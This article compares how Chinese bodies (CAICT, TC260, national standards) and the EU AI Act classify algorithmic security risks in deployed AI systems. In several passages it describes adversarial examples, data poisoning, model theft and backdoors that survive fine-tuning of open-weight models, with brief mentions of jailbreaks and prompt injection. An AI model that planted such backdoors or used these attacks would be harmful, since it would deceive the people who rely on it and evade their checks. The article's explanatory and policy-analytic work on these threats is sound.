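# Algorithmic security risks in deployed AI systems: how national frameworks classify adversarial inputs, model flaws and opaque decisions

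## What is an algorithmic security risk?

An algorithmic security risk is a danger that comes from an AI model's design, learned behaviour or decisions, rather than from its network, its stored data or its users' intentions. The phrase comes from China, where the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, used it in a 2018 white paper. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) contains excerpts in English. European, American and other authorities address many of the same risks under different names.

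The term "algorithmic security risk" covers adversarial inputs, model flaws and opaque decisions. An adversarial input is designed to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output, such as an advertisement that a spammer words to get past a mail filter. A model flaw is a weakness in the trained model itself, and it can cause harm without an attacker. For example, a camera system that reads road signs well at noon may misread them in low evening sun. A decision is opaque when nobody can give an accurate, usable explanation of it, as when a bank's own staff cannot tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

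### How a trained model gets its behaviour

The developers of a trained model choose a general form of calculation and let a computer fit the details to data, whereas a programmer who writes a tax calculator decides every rule in it. The *AI Security Standardization White Paper* (2019), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes a trained model as a function, y = f(x), made up of the network's structure and the values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

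Take a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay. It has records of past loans, each with facts about a borrower (x) and the outcome (y). The computer starts with arbitrary parameter values θ, calculates a prediction f(x; θ) for each record, and measures the distance between prediction and outcome with a formula called a loss function, L. It then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. In symbols, training looks for the θ that minimises

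(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

over the n records. Afterwards the bank usually fixes the parameters and runs the model on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some systems, spam filters and recommendation engines among them, go on learning in use.

Reading the code of such a model does little to help predict what it will do. The code sets out the structure and the training procedure, but the same code trained on another bank's loans would produce different parameters and therefore different decisions. A deep learning system typically has millions or even billions of parameters, and few correspond to a rule that a person could check. An engineer will not find a line of code that refused a particular applicant. Engineers can feed in inputs and watch the outputs, but they cannot try every possible input.

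### Where the category ends

TC260 gives several examples that help tell the neighbouring risks apart. In February 2019 the facial recognition company SenseNets leaked information on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because it had left a database without a password. That risk lay in the stored data, and a flawless model would not have prevented the leak. In 2017 criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to pose as relatives of their victims. The software worked as its makers intended, and the harm came from the people using it. Chinese security firms have also repeatedly found vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and Caffe, the software libraries on which developers build models. CAICT counts such weaknesses as cybersecurity risks, and programmers can patch them like other software bugs.

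An attacker can alter a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this among the well-known attacks. The problem lies in what the model learned about signs, and there is no faulty line of code to patch. The attack also involves no break-in to the car, no leaked records and no misuse by the driver.

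Training data blurs the boundary between data risks and algorithmic risks because it is stored as data and then shapes the model's parameters. Data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training records so that the finished model misbehaves, therefore involves tampering with both the data and the model. Bias has also been classified both ways. CAICT filed biased training data under data security in 2018, while TC260 filed biased results under algorithm models in 2019.

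### Safety and security

In English, people who work on AI often separate safety, which concerns harm without an attacker, from security, which concerns harm with one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. For example, a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic may still be open to remote hacking, and a medical model that is secure against data theft may still harm patients because it is biased.

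They argue for keeping the two apart with an analogy from message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has damaged the message. A 32-bit checksum fails to detect random damage roughly once in four billion times. But it never detects changes made on purpose by Eve, because she calculates a fresh checksum for her altered message. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve does not have.

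Mud and stickers on a stop sign may trigger the same weakness in a vision system, but mud lands at random, while an attacker searches for a pattern that works. A carmaker that tests its system on ten thousand photographs of dirty signs learns how often dirt causes errors, but very little about how easily an attacker could cause them with stickers.

The two kinds of failure overlap. An attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash, and a predictable bias may do little harm until someone notices it and exploits it. Not everyone divides safety from security in the same way. Lin and colleagues note with some regret that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use under "safety". *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as the overarching objective and security as the specific protection against adversaries, which makes security part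 of safety, whereas Lin and colleagues treat them as parallel categories. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the Center for AI Policy, described the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

### The translation of 安全

Chinese has one word, 安全 (anquan), for both "safety" and "security", so anyone translating a Chinese AI document into English has to choose between them. The translators of TC260's 2019 white paper, working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain in a note that they use "security" wherever the choice is debatable because it suits most of the text better.

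CSET instead changed "security" to "safety" when it translated a national standard on generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Chinese drafters' own English title was "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET's translators judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

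These translation choices can easily mislead an English reader. TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in 2024, five years after its "AI Security" white paper. Both Chinese titles use 安全, but the English titles might suggest that the committee had turned its attention from attackers to accidents. TC260 provided the framework's English text itself, and even there the wording varies between "safety risks", "security risks" and "safety and security risks". The journal article by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) on risks of large language models has "Security Governance" in its English title for 安全治理, which TC260 translates as "safety governance".

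安全 also covers political content, which English readers would not expect from either "safety" or "security". Under the 2025 standard, a generative model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, as Alex Colville notes in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). A model's score on this test is poor evidence of its robustness, or how well it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. But the standard also addresses security in the narrowest English sense by requiring providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and later activates with a chosen trigger.

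Context usually shows which meaning an author intends. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) uses context to interpret a July 2024 Communist Party decision that called for oversight of AI 安全. Because the clause appears among provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, Sheehan concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety. China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes also require 安全 evaluations, but those were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed on citizens' rights.

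The term "algorithmic security risk" is ambiguous in the same way. CAICT placed black-box algorithms and model defects in the category, and both can cause harm without an attacker, so "security" here has the broad sense of 安全, which covers both safety and security.

### Threat models

When a risk involves an attacker, engineers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST sorts attacks on predictive systems along these lines. An attacker may want to deny others use of a system, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information, which for NIST includes the model's parameters. Capabilities range from control over training data or source code to query access, which lets the attacker send inputs and see outputs as any customer can.

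Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, architecture and training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks lie in between; for example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require no special knowledge or access. Researchers study white-box attacks to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. These attacks are also possible in practice, because a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives everyone something close to white-box access.

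Suppose three people want to attack the bank's credit model. An applicant who wants a loan knows nothing about the model and can change only what goes on the form. A competitor who wants to copy the model can submit thousands of invented applications and record the scores, which is a form of model extraction. A dishonest employee can read the parameters and insert false records into next year's training data. Limiting the number of applications per customer would hinder the competitor but not the employee. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the vendor says which attackers it is robust against. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attackers but later failed against stronger ones.

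The term "black box" has two meanings that are easily confused. A black-box *attack* is one in which the attacker lacks knowledge of the system, while a black-box *algorithm* is one whose decisions nobody can explain. A large network can therefore be a black box in the second sense even to a white-box attacker who knows all its parameters.

Threat models cover only some algorithmic security risks. NIST's taxonomy excludes ordinary cyberattacks on the platforms that host AI, as well as flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. A bank worried that a recession would make its old loan records a poor guide to new borrowers has no attacker to describe, so it has to describe the conditions in which its model must work.

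### Guidance, standards and law

An official classification can be guidance, a technical standard or binding law, and a company that ignores it faces different consequences in each case. NIST's taxonomy is guidance. It provides a vocabulary and a list of countermeasures, and organisations decide how much risk to accept. TC260's 2024 framework is also guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that framework as a governance "toolbox" whose main value lay in preparing more detailed rules.

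A technical standard sets requirements that an inspector can check. Under the Chinese standard of 2025, a provider must sample each proposed data source and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The GB/T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so companies are in principle free to depart from it. But it was written to support the filing and testing of models, and according to China Media Project, no company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the internet regulator and passing that regulator's standards. A nominally voluntary standard can therefore affect which models reach the market. CSET, in its introduction to the translation, doubts that officials can enforce the more stringent measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

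The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that creates enforceable duties for high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. But binding laws can still be imprecise. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Act among the laws that analysts should check for ambiguous terms.

### What a good classification does

A classification of risks is useful if it covers the full range of risks, separates their causes and helps people work out what to test or fix. Gaps in coverage can leave systems exposed to both attacks and accidents. Gekker and colleagues want security standards to cover hardware, software, suppliers and AI-specific attacks, and to address unintentional failures as well as deliberate ones, since a strong defence in one part of a system does little good if an attacker can go round it.

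The cause of a failure matters because it determines the repair. Suppose the bank's model starts refusing reliable borrowers from one district. If somebody poisoned the training data, the bank needs to find and remove the false records. If the old records contain too few people from the district, it needs to gather more data. If a new employer has changed the local economy since the bank collected the records, it needs to retrain the model on recent loans. A heading such as "wrong decisions" would cover all three cases, so it would not help the bank choose between these remedies.

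The last requirement is the hardest to meet. TC260 made a start in 2019 by pairing each danger with a quality that counters it: fairness for bias, explicability and transparency for black boxes, robustness for algorithm flaws, and controllability for abuse. But an engineer told to improve robustness still needs to know against what, by how much and by what measure. Gekker and colleagues make the same point about model weights, the parameters that a thief would want to copy. A duty to "adequately protect" them is too vague to verify, whereas an auditor can verify encryption, access controls or the time a monitor takes to detect an intrusion. Several of these authors work for companies that sell AI security services and disclose that they could profit from such standards, but the argument for measurable requirements holds up without their support.

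CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI 安全 governance, lists among the field's problems that testing is harder than in traditional network and data security and that defences are still exploratory. Classifications therefore involve a trade-off between covering more failures and giving enough detail to test for them. NIST can attach known attacks and countermeasures to its headings partly because it leaves out every failure that has no attacker. CAICT's 2018 category, "algorithmic model defects", includes those failures, but an engineer would need much more detail than the label gives to design a test.

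## How do China's AI safety frameworks classify these risks?

Chinese institutions have changed what counts as algorithmic security risk several times since CAICT named the category in 2018. It has always included opaque decisions, while adversarial inputs, poisoned data and bias have moved between categories. CAICT and the standards committee TC260 wrote the main classifications, and neither body makes law. Their categories affect companies mostly through technical standards, which have to define a category such as "robustness" by things an assessor can count or look up.

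### CAICT's four groups of 2018

According to DigiChina's translation, CAICT divided the risks that AI brings to cyberspace into four groups. Cybersecurity risks, which include backdoors, come from weaknesses in networks and in the software frameworks used to build models. Data risks include biased training data, tampering and leaks of private information. Information risks concern the content that AI products produce or spread. Algorithmic risks cover algorithm design and the resulting decisions, as well as black-box algorithms and model defects. Beyond cyberspace, CAICT named societal risks, such as unemployment, and national security risks, such as military use.

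The one-sentence definition of algorithmic risk doesn't mention attackers. CAICT's recommendations include adversarial inputs in a list of technical bottlenecks, along with "non-explainability" and weak adaptability to uncertain environments. The English phrase is "poor robustness against sample", which presumably means adversarial samples.

CAICT attributed much of the danger to the immaturity of AI technology "at this stage", which implies that the risks should shrink as the technology matures. It recommended more research, shared libraries of test samples and a public platform for testing and certification. In January 2026, CAICT still described defences as exploratory and said that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

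### Attacks and hidden dangers

In its 2019 white paper, TC260 instead defined an AI security risk as the possibility that a threat uses a vulnerability in an AI asset to cause an incident. In a burglary, the burglar is the threat and the unlocked window is the vulnerability. The committee therefore described attacks and "hidden dangers" in separate parts of the paper, and it sorted the hidden dangers mostly by asset, such as algorithm models, data and infrastructure.

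The attacks come in four kinds. Adversarial examples are inputs altered in ways that people typically do not notice but that cause the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Data poisoning requires access to training data, so it works best against systems that keep learning or are regularly retrained, such as spam filters and recommendation engines. An attacker can steal a model by querying it repeatedly or, if it runs on a phone, by recovering the file through ordinary reverse engineering. TC260 also included attacks on the surrounding system, such as hijacking a program's control flow, which mainly exploit the software rather than what the model has learned.

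TC260 described the damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic goals of information security. Stealing a model breaches confidentiality. Poisoning damages the integrity of the data and the availability of the model. Adversarial examples leave the training data intact but undermine the model's integrity and usability. Bias and opacity don't fit this scheme well because they can occur without an attacker, and TC260 covered them under hidden dangers.

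TC260's account of hidden dangers in algorithm models begins with a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It cites research in which more accurate models were generally less robust to adversarial examples, and robustness had a linear relationship with the logarithm of the error rate. If that holds, each halving of the error rate reduces robustness by about the same amount. A bank that chooses the credit model with the best score on past loans could therefore pick the one that is easiest to fool.

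TC260 was also concerned about data and operating conditions. Training data may not cover some situations that arise in use, and ordinary changes in light, angle or contrast can have unpredictable effects on a vision model. In a self-driving car, where the model has to respond in real time, interference with the incoming data immediately leads to a wrong judgment. Bias can come from a developer's views or from badly chosen data, and TC260 named lending, employment and crime assessment as areas where it could seriously harm people. TC260 discussed black-box models largely as an obstacle to public trust in finance, healthcare and transport.

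The two parts of the paper overlap because every attack exploits a weakness. TC260 lists adversarial examples as an attack and robustness to them among the hidden dangers. It also treats poisoning as both an attack and a data quality problem. This repetition does little harm in practice, because a security team watching for attacks can use the first part and a development team repairing weaknesses can use the second.

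### CAICT's framework for companies

CAICT published a framework for companies that build and run AI in December 2020. Its partners were Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and RealAI, which makes AI security tools. *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei et al., 2020) limits its scope to risks internal to AI: those from infrastructure, from design and development, and from uncontrolled decisions that follow directly from either. It leaves deliberate misuse to the law and to regulators. It sometimes goes beyond this scope, recommending techniques for detecting deepfakes and using deepfakes as one of its three case studies.

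The framework sorts protective techniques by whether they protect an AI application's business functions, algorithms, training data or software platform. The five algorithm security tasks are robustness, fairness, explainability, intellectual property protection and evaluation.

To improve robustness, developers can train a model on noisy, rotated or adversarial inputs, add randomness that makes attacks harder to tune, or limit the influence of unusual samples. Wei and colleagues use Gmail as an example of the last method. Between 2017 and 2018, attackers tried four times to skew its spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. They argue that capping the training data taken from each user would prevent this, though an attacker with enough accounts could probably get round the cap.

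To improve fairness, developers can build a constraint into training or adjust decisions afterwards, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. To explain decisions, they can use a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree, or estimate how much each part of an input affected the result. Watermarking helps an owner prove that a model was stolen. The developer marks a few training samples and gives them a chosen label, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor. If a suspect model gives the marked samples the same label, it is probably a copy.

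Some of these tasks are much easier to test than others. For natural robustness, a tester can add noise, blur, fog or frost to images, shift them or change their brightness, and count the errors. For adversarial robustness, the tester simulates attacks with tools such as Foolbox or Cleverhans, or with products from Baidu and RealAI, which helped write the framework. Fairness tests compare a system's performance across groups. For explainability, Wei and colleagues knew of no quantitative method. Assessors relied on whether people found the reasons for a decision clear, and the framework describes the lack of a credible measure as a prominent bottleneck.

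Adversarial inputs appear under three of the four parts. Business security covers detectors that screen incoming data, algorithm security covers adversarial training, and data security covers methods that clean a suspicious image before the model processes it. This grouping makes sense as a guide to where engineers would install each defence, but it is confusing as a classification of risks.

The risks in the bank lending case study are data leaks, data that institutions cannot combine, and compliance with data protection rules. Its remedies are ways to compute on data without handing it over. The case study does not mention biased or unexplained loan refusals, although fairness and explainability are two of the five algorithm tasks. Wei and colleagues also ranked companies' security capabilities in five levels, from secure design up to lawful action against attackers, and judged that existing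 techniques could support only the lowest two.

### Six model risks in the 2024 framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, and divides the inherent risks into three groups, covering models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. The first group has six entries.

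| Risk | What TC260 describes | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Nobody can predict or trace outputs, so errors are hard to correct and responsibility is hard to assign | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Developers' biases or poor data lead to discriminatory results | No |
| Robustness | Changing surroundings or malicious interference reduce performance or cause wrong decisions | Sometimes |
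| Stealing and tampering | Attackers copy or alter a model's parameters, structure or functions, or insert a backdoor | Yes |
| Unreliable output | Generative models present false or unreasonable content as fact | No |
| Adversarial attack | Carefully designed inputs mislead or manipulate a model | Yes |

TC260 counts malicious interference under "robustness", so that category overlaps with "adversarial attack". A stop sign that someone has deliberately altered fits both categories, while one with mud on it fits only robustness. A company that reports a single robustness score could therefore mean performance in bad weather, resistance to attackers or both.

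Backdoors also appear twice. Stealing and tampering covers backdoors inserted into the model, while AI systems covers those in the programming interfaces, toolkits and platforms that developers use. This separation is reasonable because a developer can patch a toolkit but may have to retrain a model. However, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and TC260 mentions only lost accuracy and reliability in its entry on poisoning, under data risks.

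The "unreliable output" entry covers what developers call hallucination and reflects the spread of generative AI since the earlier documents. It describes a symptom without identifying a cause, so it gives developers little guidance on what to fix. Prompt injection has no entry of its own, and the closest mention is TC260's reference to malicious "inductions" in the robustness entry.

TC260 covers countermeasures for these six risks in two short paragraphs. It asks developers to keep improving explainability and predictability, and it calls for secure development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and increase robustness. Neither paragraph names theft, hallucination or adversarial attacks. In its guidelines for particular groups, TC260 adds that developers should test regularly, assess how well a product tolerates outside interference and keep the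 ability to return to an earlier version. Service providers should make sure that systems keep a minimum level of function through faults and attacks. TC260 specifies no error rate, attack method or test size.

By 2024 the same problems had been under quite different headings:

| Problem | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Algorithms | Algorithm models | Algorithms | Models and algorithms |
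| Bias | Data | Algorithm models | Algorithms; data | Models and algorithms; data; ethics |
| Data poisoning | Data, as tampering | Attacks; data | Algorithms; data | Data |
| Adversarial inputs | No heading of their own | Attacks; algorithm models | Business; algorithms; data | Models and algorithms, twice |

Opacity probably stayed put because it involves no attacker, no corrupted record and no faulty software, so no other heading suits it.

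### Version 2.0 and open models

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response team organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement.

The core of the 2024 list remained in place in 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) gives bias, robustness and adversarial attacks as examples of technical risks and still places poisoning among data risks. Robustness and adversarial attacks remain separate items, although they overlap.

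Version 2.0 made larger changes outside this core. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new third class of "derivative" risks, which are the broad effects of large-scale use, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. The 2024 text of version 1.0 has only two classes and puts changes to employment and education under the ethical risks of application, although Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to that version.

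TC260 also gave much more attention to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can adapt them. In 2024 it wrote two sentences on the risk that flaws in a foundation model would pass to models built on it. It classified this as an application risk in cyberspace, although the flaw lies in the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers version 2.0 the first authoritative treatment of open-weight risks and links the change to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers. One concern is that defects in a base model could multiply as users fine-tune and deploy it. Another is that criminals could more easily train malicious models, which is a misuse risk rather than a flaw in the original model.

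Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all start from the same free model. Each fine-tunes it, adjusting its existing parameters to fit a smaller set of the organisation's own examples. If the base model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a rare trigger, the trigger will probably appear in none of the three sets, so fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the behaviour. The original developer can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the copies. Each organisation may test only its own application and so miss a flaw that they all share.

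Outside analysts see version 2.0 as more practical than version 1.0. The Carnegie Endowment finds its discussion of risks and possible mitigations more detailed and actionable. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures across development, deployment, operation and use. These include being able to roll back to earlier versions and checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. The technical measures now include adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. This gives developers a method to try, which the two paragraphs from 2024 did not. Developers also need to know how strong an attack the model has to withstand, and China relies on technical standards for that kind of detail.

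### From categories to tests

In December 2020, Wei and colleagues mentioned that a Chinese national standard for assessing machine learning algorithms was in progress. Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, completed a draft in July 2021. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), GB/T 42888-2023, came out in August 2023 and took effect in March 2024.

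The standard covers algorithms from design to decommissioning and applies to companies that develop them or use them in a service. It sets security requirements and methods for assessing them, with a process that runs from preparation and a written plan to a final report. CSET described the assessment procedures as a way to find out how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks in its introduction to the translated draft by Shangguan and colleagues.

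In the national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, "algorithm security" covers more than resistance to attack. Going by the contents list, the requirements and methods for algorithm technology take up about seven pages, while two appendices on recommendation services take up about fifteen, roughly half of the standard. "Recommendation" here includes personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, generated content and scheduling decisions. Other bodies have also written their own standards, such as the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), which took effect at the end of December 2025.

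The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025, 2025) sets public pass marks for generative AI and lists 31 content risks in five groups. The first eight risks are violations of socialist core values. Nine more concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, relate to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

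A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month. Each risk in the political and discrimination groups needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. An assessor then takes samples.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
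|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model outputs, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

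In the last test, the assessor checks that the model answers ordinary questions, including ones about China's political system, history and beliefs, because a model could avoid producing forbidden content by refusing every question.

The 90 percent mark applies to all the outputs together, with no minimum for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 badly would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. The score therefore gives a fair idea of how often a model produces forbidden content across the question bank, but a model with a high score can still have a serious weakness on one subject.

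Providers must inspect their models for backdoors and monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. Assessors verify both by reviewing documents: a plan for detecting malicious inputs, the monitoring logs, a method for finding backdoors and the records of its use. They do not have to attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed. The review can reveal that a provider has never looked for backdoors, but it cannot establish that the provider's method would have found one.

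A lack of tools does not fully explain the difference. Five years earlier, Wei and colleagues had listed several tools for adversarial testing, mostly for image models, and a Chinese communications standards body was already working on methods to test the adversarial robustness of face recognition. The 2025 standard gives explainability even less attention. Providers disclose a service's limitations and a summary of its models and algorithms, but they do not have to explain any particular answer to a user.

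### Grading and the law

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed that China grade AI systems and register those whose computing and reasoning capacity reached "a certain threshold", but it didn't define the grades or the threshold. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this version, which only sorted risks into categories, with the EU's AI Act, which sets different requirements for four risk levels.

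Version 2.0 has five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC lists three criteria for choosing between them: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance Privacy Implications in EU and China Frameworks* lists the same three. A program for sorting one family's holiday photographs would presumably rank low on all of them. A national bank's credit model, applied to millions of people, would rank higher on scenario and scale, and an agent that could also move customers' money would rank higher on intelligence.

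These criteria mostly reflect how much damage a failure could do rather than how easily the model fails. Two national banks with similar credit models could receive the same grade even if changing a few words on an application form would cause an error in one model but not the other. Such grading can still work if the grade determines how much testing a system needs and the testing covers this kind of weakness. TC260 took a step toward this in 2024 when it called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels.

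Ease of attack can also count towards a risk's grade. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found existing schemes for classifying and grading language-model risks fragmented, and proposed one with three levels: high, medium and low. They divided risks between the model's internal security and its applications, and analysed real incidents using both AI and human experts. They adapted DREAD, a scoring method from software security, to set the grades. The original DREAD rates a threat's damage, how reliably attackers can repeat it, how easily they can exploit it, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover.

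When version 2.0 came out, TC260 still lacked a detailed method for assigning AI systems to its five levels. According to SESEC, the committee was inviting experts at the time to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Without agreed rules for scoring each criterion, two assessors could easily place the same system at different levels.

Chinese regulators have been cautious about binding AI law for years. Wei and colleagues described them similarly in 2020, when separate ministries were guiding self-driving cars, deepfakes, finance and medicine. In 2025 Geopolitechs reported that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's framework. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that industry urgently needed an overall framework for action.

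Version 2.0, like its predecessor, is only guidance, but TC260's technical documents can quickly develop into standards. The committee published a technical document on generative AI in February 2024, and by April 2025 its requirements had become the basis of the standard GB/T 45654.

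## How does European Union law classify them?

For high-risk AI systems, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) separates accidental failures from attacks and treats opaque decisions as a matter of transparency rather than security. It has no single heading for algorithmic security risks. The European Union began with this binding law, whereas China first published its categories and then wrote standards to make them testable. Most of the standards that should explain how to comply with the Act are still unfinished.

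EU lawmakers have listed these risks together at least once. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, has a recital (an explanatory paragraph) on the risks "inherent to AI systems". It names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency, which is much the same ground as TC260's 2024 list of model risks. The binding articles split that ground up:

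| Problem | Article | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | 10 | Provider |
| Errors, faults and changing surroundings | 15(4) | Provider |
| Biased outputs that feed back into the system | 15(4) | Provider |
| Poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws | 15(5) | Provider |
| Outputs that the system's user cannot interpret | 13 | Provider |
| Decisions that the affected person cannot understand | 86 | Deployer |

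The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and runs its own credit model is both.

### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

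Article 15(4), on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. If a hospital's scanner starts producing blurred images, for instance, the system could stop and pass them to a radiologist, which would make the patient safer without improving the model's ability to read such images.

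The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rejects good borrowers from one district, the bank never collects data showing that they would have repaid, and a model that keeps learning from the bank's data will go on rejecting them. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

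Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained component that goes into the finished model. Confidentiality attacks extract information about the model or its training data.

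Mud on a stop sign therefore falls under robustness, while a sticker designed to fool the camera falls under cybersecurity. TC260's 2024 framework put the sticker in two categories. The Act also groups attacks together whatever they target, whereas TC260 separated data poisoning from adversarial inputs.

### Legal terms and technical terms

Engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, so the Act's narrower use can confuse them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's "robustness" to natural robustness and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness. A carmaker that measures how often stickers fool its camera is therefore gathering evidence for the cybersecurity requirement, even if its engineers call the result a robustness score.

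The drafting history supports this translation. The EU's expert group on AI put resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the European Commission kept it under robustness in a 2020 white paper. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the AI Act.

Recital 27 is inconsistent with the rest of the final text because it uses "technical robustness" in the older sense, which includes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of the 2019 guidelines, which the recital cites. That seems right, since recitals are not strictly binding and recital 76 describes cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, much as Article 15(5) does.

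Other EU laws cause more difficulty. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental harm, and a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In 2026, the EU added a similar route for products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of products with digital elements. The broader definition does little harm if the certificate also covers attacks on the model. But a certificate for ordinary software security could omit those attacks, and a certificate counts only for the requirements it covers.

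It is also unclear whether the words "unauthorised third parties" cover some attackers. A dishonest employee who slips false records into a bank's training data is not obviously a third party, and may have permission to edit those records. On a literal reading, Article 15(5) would not cover this attack, although it mentions data poisoning. The bank might still have to guard against it under Article 15(4), which covers faults that arise from interaction with people. Nolte and colleagues also classify jailbreaks, in which a user words prompts to get round a language model's safety limits, under cybersecurity. This classification requires that a user with permission to use the model can count as unauthorised when attacking it.

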